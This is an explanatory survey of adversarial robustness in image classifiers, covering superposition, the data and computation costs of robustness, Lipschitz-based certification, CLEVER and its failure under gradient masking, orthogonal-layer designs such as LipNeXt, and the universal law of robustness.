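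Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 input values into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the inputs were active less often, the networks stored more features and generally became easier to attack, except where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features.

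For a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time, and found that the activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct. This suggests that the more robust networks had less superposition, but it doesn't show that superposition made the ordinary network vulnerable.

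In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied a small linear network with fewer hidden dimensions than classes and derived the best perturbation from the overlaps between class directions. PGD found nearly the same perturbation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features similarly.

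They then narrowed the last hidden layer of image classifiers and measured how well overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of uninvolved classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, one per class. The superposition account therefore works best when the layer is unusually narrow, and the two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

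*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training reduces superposition when a task is hard relative to the network's size, but that on easy tasks networks may represent more features instead. A simple version of the account predicts that adversarial training always reduces superposition.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts. In its experiment, the 100-input toy network had 30 strong inputs and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsity levels tested. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition as a by-product of discarding fragile features. However, the setup nearly guaranteed that the weak inputs would be dropped, because the attack radius was several times the largest value a weak input could take.

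### The price in training data

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it may take more examples than finding one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied this in 2018 using two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, where every entry of θ is about 1 in size. The noise in each input value has a standard deviation σ that grows as d^(1/4), where d is the number of input values.

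A single training example x with label y gives a good linear classifier, with weights w = yx. With d = 10,000 features and noise of standard deviation σ = 6, each weight is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus noise. On a new input, the correct parts add up to a margin of about 10,000. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier is right 99.7% of the time.

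An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the noise in the weights adds up under attack instead of canceling. With one training example, that sum is about 48,500, so an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the margin by about 24,000 and almost always succeeds. Averaging n training examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. With n = 100, the sum falls to about 10,200, so the same attack lowers the margin by only about 5,100 and the classifier is almost perfectly robust.

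The noise in the weights must fall to about the size of the signal, which requires n to be around σ², and σ² grows as √d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, up to a logarithmic factor, any learning algorithm needs on the order of √d times as many examples for robust learning in this model as for ordinary learning. The factor √d is 55 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images and 388 for ImageNet, although the theorem's constants are unknown for photographs.

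The gains from training on millions of generated images are consistent with the idea that robust learning needs more data. Ilyas and colleagues see this need as a natural consequence of their own account, since a learner that must ignore fragile features gets less information from each example. They add that a shortage of data alone would not explain why networks could learn the real classes from adversarial perturbations.

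### The price in computation

Learning a robust classifier may also take too much computation, even when there is enough data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved in 2018 that for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm can find one from relatively few examples, but it may need exponential time. They also constructed a two-class task on which a simple linear classifier is accurate and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm of a certain kind can learn a robust one.

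Ilyas and colleagues explain that the construction adds a faint signal to every input that encodes its label. An efficient learner can use this signal to classify clean inputs perfectly, but a small perturbation erases the signal. The inputs also contain a robust pattern, but it is too well hidden to find in reasonable time.

The hardness result covers statistical-query algorithms, which learn from approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. Many standard methods, including common forms of gradient descent, can work this way. But the task is artificial, and adversarial training produces partly robust classifiers for photographs. The theorem shows that a computational barrier is possible, but there is no direct evidence of one for image data.

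### The measured loss of clean accuracy

Bunzel's July 2026 survey compared the clean accuracy of each of the 186 models in RobustBench with two baselines, the best published ordinary classifier on the same dataset and an ordinary classifier with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Test set and radius | Robust models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
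|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. Comparing robust and ordinary models with the same architecture removes between 37% and 55% of the accuracy gap, so much of the gap arises because the best ordinary models use stronger designs. A few robust models are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points.

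The matched comparison is still rough. Bunzel matched 184 models, but 94 of them were matched to a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one. The ordinary figures also come from different papers with different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust models on the two ℓ∞ CIFAR tests used additional training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show what causes the gap.

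### Loss forced by the data and loss caused by training

The data force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness if no classifier can be both accurate and robust at the radius in question. Tsipras and colleagues proved that such data are possible. Their model depends on an attacker who can make inputs of one class look exactly like inputs of the other. This seems uncommon for photographs at the usual radii, because *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found the classes much farther apart than those radii. But in a test by Bartoldson and colleagues, perturbations within 8/255 made about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images unrecognisable as their labelled class.

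Data can contain fragile features without forcing a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe two-class data on which ordinary training finds a perfectly accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues allow that a perfect classifier may exist for a real dataset. If one does, they would explain the trade-off by saying that current networks depend on fragile features to reach their accuracy and lose some of it when training removes those features.

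Early robust networks lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 mostly because of how they were trained. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the 2018 network of Tsipras and colleagues had 79.6% clean and 41.9% robust accuracy, while the 2026 network of Huang and colleagues has 95.1% and 72.0%. Larger networks, generated training images and better methods recovered 15.5 points of clean accuracy on the same test photographs at the same radius, so the data did not make that loss unavoidable. Because clean accuracy is now 95.1%, any loss that the data do make unavoidable at 72% robust accuracy is below 5 points. It could be larger at 90% robust accuracy, which no network has reached.

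The evidence from the other datasets is less clear. The ten most robust models in Bunzel's survey trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ radius, but by 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, so some of the earlier loss there was also not inherent in the dataset. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data is a plausible reason for its large gap, but Bunzel's comparison cannot test this.

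## Limiting how fast a model's output can change

A stronger attack can always lower the robust accuracy measured for an adversarially trained network. A guarantee requires a limit on how much any possible perturbation can change the scores. One way to get this limit is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant L, which lets us compute a certified radius from the margin at an image.

### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

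Suppose L applies to the whole list of class scores, with input and output changes both measured by their ℓ2 size. A perturbation of size r then moves the list by at most Lr. To change the prediction, an attacker must make the drop a in the top score and the rise b in a rival's score add up to at least the margin M. Since a² + b² cannot exceed (Lr)², a + b is at most √2·Lr, which it reaches when a and b both equal Lr/√2. Therefore, no perturbation smaller than M/(√2·L) can change the prediction.

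*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this result and used it to certify large networks. Brau and colleagues give a version for other measures of perturbation size. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the constant is 2 instead of √2, because the top score can fall by Lr while the rival's rises by Lr.

The three-pixel classifier gives class A the score 2x₁ + 2x₃ and class B the score x₂ + 1.44. Its scores change fastest when the first and third pixels brighten equally, which raises A's score by 2√2 ≈ 2.83 times the length of the change, so L = 2.83. At the plain grey image the margin is 0.06, and the certified radius is 0.06/(√2 × 2.83) = 0.015. This radius is valid but a quarter smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, 0.02, because the formula allows for B's score rising as fast as A's falls, while B's score can rise only about a third as fast.

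Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter bound for networks whose last layer is linear. For each rival class, they bound how fast the lead can change by multiplying the Lipschitz constant of all the earlier layers by the length of the difference between the two classes' final weights. The three-pixel classifier has no earlier layers, so the bound is the length of (2, −1, 2), which is 3. The certified radius is then 0.06/3 = 0.02, which is exact.

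### Why a large margin is not enough

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 multiplies every margin and L by 100, so the decision boundary and the certified radii stay the same. *LiST* (2026) uses this relationship in training, where dividing the scores by a constant called the temperature has the same effect as dividing L by it.

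L = 1 is therefore only a choice of scale. Dividing a network's scores by a known L gives a network with constant 1, the same predictions and the same certified radii. The hard part is knowing L and getting margins that are large compared with it.

### Multiplying the layers' constants

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix lengthens any vector. Programs usually estimate it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix lengthens most. Most activation functions, including the ReLU, have a constant of 1. If one layer amplifies changes by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they amplify changes by at most 6. The product of all the layers' constants is therefore an upper bound on L.

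This bound is usually far too high for ordinary networks. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is their product, 100, but together they return the input unchanged and the true constant is 1. The bound is exact only if the input direction each layer amplifies most comes out in the direction the next layer amplifies most.

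Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured the gap on small networks with two inputs, for which a grid search gives nearly the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. With ten layers, the figures were 19,248 and 17.1. Scaman and Virmaux also calculated that if each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, each activation layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π. For a network with five linear layers and four activation layers between them, the product would be about 100 times too large.

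Their own method, which bounds pairs of neighbouring layers together, reduced the ten-layer figure to 2,463 and the bound for a trained AlexNet from 36 million to about 5 million. With L = 5 million, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.0000014, which is too small to be useful.

Computing L exactly is impractical. Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The steepest slope depends on which ReLUs are on, and 100 ReLUs have about 10³⁰ on-off patterns. Good approximations are possible for small networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) poses the problem as a semidefinite programme, a kind of convex optimisation, and its bounds almost match the true constants of networks trained on MNIST.

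Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the sources of the certificate's looseness for an ordinary MNIST network. Most of it came from the product bound on L, which was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. That slope was only 1.13 times the steepest slope near a typical image, and the perturbations that DeepFool found were 1.8 times as large as a certificate based on the local slope. The median certified radius was 0.012, compared with a median of 0.97 for the shortest perturbations found.

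### CLEVER: estimating the slope near one image

The constant L covers every possible input, including images unlike any photograph, but certifying one image requires only the steepest slope within some distance R of it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains that for ℓp perturbations this local constant is the largest ℓq norm of the gradient in that region, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the predicted class leads a rival class by M at that image, and the lead has local constant K, no perturbation smaller than both M/K and R can change the prediction to that rival.

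Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating the local constant from random samples. Their robustness score, CLEVER, works as follows for one image and one rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the lead at each point and keep the largest gradient size.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
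4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as the local constant.
5. Divide the lead at the image by this constant. If the result is above 5, use 5.

The fourth step relies on extreme value theory. If the maxima of large samples converge to any distribution, it belongs to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper limit, so the fit can estimate a steepest slope that none of the 512,000 samples reached.

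CLEVER needs no attack and works on large networks. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with rival classes chosen at random, the average ℓ2 score was 0.30, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed perturbations averaging 0.65. The score should be the smaller of the two, since a lower bound on the distance to the boundary cannot exceed the length of a successful perturbation.

But for Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, the ℓ2 score exceeded the attack's perturbation on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the rival class. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. They were larger for an MNIST network that capped each ReLU's output as a defence. With random rival classes, the network's average score was 2.57, but the attack succeeded with perturbations averaging 1.92.

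*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a case in which CLEVER fails completely. Rounding each pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to an undefended network hardly changes the network's predictions. But the rounded input is constant between jumps, so the gradient at a randomly sampled point is almost surely zero, and the fragile network gets a CLEVER score that indicates extreme robustness.

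CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps does not have. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples almost never land on one, and the score is still far too high. Rounding errors can also silently turn small gradients into zeros. Goodfellow stresses that CLEVER's score only estimates a bound and should not be treated as one.

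Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. A designer who knows about the rounding step can ignore it when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. With the second most likely class as the rival, the average score was 0.142 without any defence, 0.102 with coarser pixel values and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking steps no longer raised the score.

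The reply deals only with masking that the designer knows about. The substitute gradients also differ from those of the network in use, so the theorem behind the score no longer applies to that network. CLEVER is therefore useful for comparing networks, but it cannot certify that a network is robust.

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use local estimates of the slope to reject suspicious inputs. An adversarial example within r of a correctly classified image is also within r of the decision boundary, so its margin is at most √2·Lr. Rejecting every input with a margin this small catches every such example, but it also rejects every clean image with a certified radius below r.

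A proven bound on L would make an ordinary network reject far too many inputs, so the detectors use an estimate of L near each input. On one CIFAR-10 network, they rejected all the adversarial examples tested, with a formal guarantee for 62% to 82% of them. They also rejected many clean images. At r = 0.5, one of the detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images on an ordinary network and 32.2% on an adversarially trained one.

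### Three ways to build a network with L = 1

Even a perfect estimate of L cannot certify a radius larger than the distance to the decision boundary, which is tiny for ordinary networks. Useful certificates need networks designed to have a small, known L. Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, as rotations and reflections do. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1 for any number of layers. The bound also tends to be tight because no layer amplifies one direction more than another, so the directions that successive layers amplify most can't be mismatched.

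The oldest of the three approaches adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, where W is a weight matrix and I is the identity matrix, so it is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that each step of gradient descent on this penalty, with a suitable step size, replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). For a layer with a single weight of 0.8, three steps change the weight to 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997.

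Each update on the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again, though, and running the correction to the end each time would take too much computation, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. If each of ten layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is 1.63. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside many networks, can undo the effect of penalties on the weights.

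A parameterisation makes the constraint exact. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into the orthogonal matrix that the layer uses. One such formula is the Cayley transform,

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ

Suppose θ has the rows (5, 0.7) and (0.2, −3). Subtracting the transpose cancels the diagonal, so A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The formula then gives W the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Any other θ would also give an orthogonal matrix, so W stays orthogonal during ordinary gradient descent on θ.

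The formula requires inverting a matrix for every layer at every training step, although the finished network can store W instead of recomputing it. Convolutional layers are harder because their weight matrices are huge. One solution is to use a Fourier transform, since a convolution splits into many small matrices in the frequency domain, and apply the formula to each. Other parameterisations only ensure that the spectral norm is at most 1. AOL, a design from 2022, rescales the weights by a factor that guarantees this bound but does not make them exactly orthogonal.

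The third approach starts with an orthogonal W and keeps it orthogonal at every step, so it needs no auxiliary matrix θ and no penalty. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, just as a straight step from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) ends slightly outside the unit circle. Turning by 0.1 radians instead leads to (0.995, 0.0998), which is on the circle. For matrices, the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would change lengths, converts the rest into a small rotation and multiplies W by it.

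*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for networks with billions of parameters. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which takes a lot of computation. Large networks train with small steps, so A is small and the first three to five terms are enough. The errors from dropping the other terms accumulate, so the method replaces each W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the training data. Omitting this correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point.

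No known method of this kind works directly on convolutions, so Hu and colleagues didn't use them. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to +1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them by one position in each of four directions, and mixes them again. Without the shifts, a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels also lowered accuracy, to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position. The design also avoids attention layers, whose standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant.

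### Training for large margins

A network with L = 1 can still have margins close to zero, which makes its certificates correct but too small to be useful. To widen the margins, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·L·c to every score except that of the true class before computing the loss, where c is the radius they want to certify. For L = 1 and c = 36/255, they add 0.2. An image with a margin of 0.15 is classified correctly, but it still counts as an error in the loss until its margin exceeds 0.2.

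On their MNIST network, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation that fooled the ordinary network. The bound on L also tightened, from 40 times the steepest slope found to about 1.4 times. On a larger network for photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, while accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack with ℓ2 size 0.5 rose from 21.0% to 55.1%. A very large c would make training pointless, because the loss would be lowest for a network that gives every image the same scores.

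Brau and colleagues describe several refinements. GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·Lε. If the extra class does not win, the prediction is certified at radius ε, so ordinary classification training also trains for certification. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adapts the added amounts to each image's strongest rival class instead of requiring the same lead over every class. The loss of Lai and colleagues gives less weight to images that already have large margins, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

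With L = 1, margins are so small that the usual conversion of scores to probabilities hardly separates the classes. A margin of 0.34 between two classes gives the higher-scoring class a probability of only 58%. Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 widens the gap between the probabilities. With a higher temperature, the training loss still favors larger margins on images the model already classifies correctly, which raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

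### What these networks can represent

A limit on L does not by itself rule out accurate classifiers. If two classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier can output half the difference between an input's distances to the two classes. This function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For every input from either class, its sign gives the right class and its absolute value is at least ε, so it certifies a radius of ε with perfect accuracy. Whether a network built from constrained layers can closely approximate such a function depends on its activation functions.

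The ReLU causes difficulties even with one input. The function |x| has slope +1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both layers then have a spectral norm of √2. Reducing both norms to 1 makes the network compute |x|/2, which halves every margin. This happens because each ReLU passes on its input for only half of the values of x.

GroupSort, an activation function from 2019, avoids this loss by dividing a layer's values into small groups and sorting each group. Sorting changes the order of the values but not the length of the vector. If a group contains x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second, and an output layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then returns exactly |x|. LipNeXt uses a related function that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

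Brau and colleagues summarise proofs that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate every function with the same Lipschitz constant, and that ReLU networks with L = 1 can too if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The GroupSort proof measures size in ℓ∞ and does not carry over directly to ℓ2. Both results cover functions with a single output, and the question is still open for functions that output a list of class scores. The results also allow networks of unlimited size, and training may not find a network that gives the desired approximation.

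### LipNeXt and earlier models

The table gives the certified accuracy that Hu and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii. Lai and colleagues designed BRONet, and SLL and LiResNet are other designs with a bounded Lipschitz constant. The last three rows are for networks also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
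| Cayley, 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL, 2022 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet, 2024 | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
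| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The largest LipNeXt has the best results at every radius. It has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet, but its lead over BRONet shrinks from 5.5 points in clean accuracy to 1.3 points at a radius of 108/255. Without generated images, AOL is still the best at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is much lower. These radii are small. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of about 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius in attack tests.

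On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters certifies 41.2% of test images at 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. BRONet, the best earlier model, certifies 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with them. LipNeXt beats the higher figure by only half a percentage point, but it did not use generated images for ImageNet and might also gain from them.

The improvement is larger at radius 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of the images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. The 22.4% comes from a separate network that Hu and colleagues trained for the larger radius, and its clean accuracy is 41.0% rather than 57.0%.

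Certification takes very little computation, since one pass through the network is enough to compute the margin. Randomized smoothing, which also bounds how fast the output can change, needs thousands of passes per image. Training is practical too. A one-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes to go through the ImageNet training set once on eight H100 chips, while the much smaller BRONet takes 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt uses only matrix multiplications and shifts, which run well with 16-bit numbers, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

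### What more size and data bring

Earlier networks of this kind stopped improving beyond modest sizes. To see whether LipNeXt does the same, Hu and colleagues trained versions of different sizes on 400 ImageNet classes and certified them at radius 1. With 32 layers, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Parameters grow with the square of the width, so each doubling of the parameters added a little under two points of certified accuracy on average. Extra depth helped less, raising certified accuracy from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and 128 layers were no better.

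A larger model helps only if there is enough data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues had found in adversarial training. A known Lipschitz constant makes each certificate valid, but margins can still be smaller on new images than on the training images.

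Training with generated images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%, a much larger gain than from any design change in the table since 2022. Then doubling the network's size added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at 108/255. On CIFAR-10, then, data has contributed most to certified accuracy at the larger radii, while size has mainly raised clean accuracy.

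Adding training data also brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite measurements by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which certified accuracy rose by about 5% with each doubling of the training set. Each further gain of that size therefore takes twice as many new images as the one before.

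## How large a model must be to fit its data smoothly

Widening LipNeXt raised its certified accuracy. A theorem that Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021, which they called the universal law of robustness, gives one reason why a network with a small Lipschitz constant may have to be large. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels with error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant L is at least of order √(nd/p), where d is the number of input dimensions.

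The formula applies to inputs scaled to a length of about 1 and labels between −1 and 1. On this scale, a function is smooth if L stays at a few units however large d is. Random inputs of length 1 lie about 1.4 apart in high dimensions, so a function with L = 1.5 can go from −1 at one of them to +1 at another. The data points are therefore far enough apart for a smooth function to fit the labels, but a model with too few parameters can only fit them with a steep one. A smooth fit takes about nd parameters, compared with about n to fit the labels at all.

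### Noise, inputs and weights

The theorem assumes some noise in the labels. The noise level σ² is the average variance of a label once the input is known. If labels are ±1 and a random 1% of them are wrong, σ² is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.04, and no function of the input can have a lower expected squared error. A model whose average squared training error is γ below σ² has fitted part of the noise. For such a model, the full bound on L is of order γ√(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor.

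The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration of measure. For every function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value at a random input differs from its average by more than t must be at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Gaussian inputs and random points on a sphere satisfy this condition. With d = 784, L = 1 and c = 1, a function differs from its average by more than 0.1 on fewer than 4% of inputs, and by more than 0.5 on fewer than one in 10⁴².

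Finally, the weights must not be astronomically large. They may grow as a power of n and d, which affects only the logarithmic factor.

### Why a small model cannot fit noise smoothly

The proof counts functions. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, and leave out constant factors:

1. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant L. Because of isoperimetry, its values at random inputs differ from their average by only about L/√d.
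2. To fit the noise, these small differences must line up with the labels across all n examples. The chance of that is about exp(−nγ²d/L²).
3. Lay a fine grid over the allowed parameter settings. Apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent, about eᵖ grid points are enough to come close to every function the model can represent.
4. The chance that any of these functions fits is at most eᵖ × exp(−nγ²d/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nγ²d/L², which rearranges to L ≥ γ√(nd/p).

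Without a limit on L, the values in the first step can vary by about 1 instead of L/√d. The same counting argument then gives a minimum of only nγ² parameters, so requiring smoothness multiplies the minimum by d.

### The example of MNIST

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each. A model with about 60,000 parameters can fit the labels, but the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, √(nd/p), is √784 = 28. The bound falls to 3.2 with 4.7 million parameters and reaches 1 with nd parameters, or about 47 million. For nearly every size from n to nd parameters, Bubeck and Sellke constructed functions whose Lipschitz constants match the bound up to a constant factor, so the general bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

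For real digits, 47 million is probably too high because neighbouring pixels vary together. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a lower effective dimension. A value between 15 and 150 reduces the estimate to between 0.9 and 9 million parameters. They compare this with the adversarially trained MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, which became robust between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, but stress that the comparison is speculative. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, more than even the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has.

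The amount of noise matters even more. For a given L, the required number of parameters is proportional to γ². If 1% of the labels are wrong, γ is at most 0.04, which reduces the required number of parameters from 47 million to about 74,000.

The proven constants are also very small. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives the bound as (γ/512)√(nd/cQ), where Q is p times a logarithm, plus a small term for the chance of failure. For coin-toss labels, Gaussian inputs and p = 60,000, the bound is less than 0.03, but any function that equals +1 at one point of a unit sphere and −1 at another has L of at least 1. The theorem therefore supports a claim about how L scales with n, d and p, but does not prove that 47 million is the minimum for MNIST.

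### Two-layer networks with unlimited weights

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about two-layer networks. If such a network has m hidden units and fits n random labels, they proposed, its Lipschitz constant L is at least of order √(n/m), however large its weights are. The network has about md parameters, so this agrees with √(nd/p). For data of MNIST's size, a smooth fit would take about 60,000 hidden units, one per image, whereas about 77 might be enough to fit the labels, judging by the parameter count.

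*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proved the conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations. The proof counts the functions the networks can compute. Counting parameter settings can't prove the conjecture, because a grid over unlimited weights has infinitely many points.

A ReLU unit bends the network's function along one hyperplane, the flat surface where the unit switches on. Units that bend the function elsewhere cannot cancel this bend at a typical point of the surface. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope in every direction lies between −L and L, so the slope can jump by at most 2L across the surface. Huge weights must therefore either make the function steep or cancel exactly, as when two units bend it along the same surface with coefficients of +1,000,000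 and −1,000,000. Merging such units gives an equivalent network with bounded coefficients, so the counting argument applies again.

The logarithmic factor weakens the bound by √log(mnd), which is about 5 for data of MNIST's size with one hidden unit per image. Nobody has shown whether this factor is necessary. Most of the conjecture is still open for smooth activations. Two nearly identical smooth units with huge coefficients of opposite sign can add up to a function with a small L, so a small L doesn't rule out huge weights.

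Shmalo also built a two-layer ReLU network with 2n hidden units that fits any n labels with L below 5 if the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. The network places a narrow bump at each training input, and the bump's height is the label. Its weights are copies of the training inputs, nd numbers in all, which helps illustrate the size in the law.

The law does not hold for three-layer networks with weights of unlimited size. Bubeck and Sellke constructed such networks that fit noisy labels with an L far below the bound for their number of parameters. With the extra layer, large weights need not make the output steep, because later layers can offset what earlier ones amplify. The weights can therefore be large enough to store more information about the labels than the counting argument allows for.

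### Less concentrated inputs

Isoperimetry excludes distributions in which extreme values are fairly common, such as independent Laplace-distributed inputs. The Laplace distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. In November 2026, Peter proved the law for suitably scaled log-concave inputs, with the same rate in n and p, as long as Q is at most 61n.

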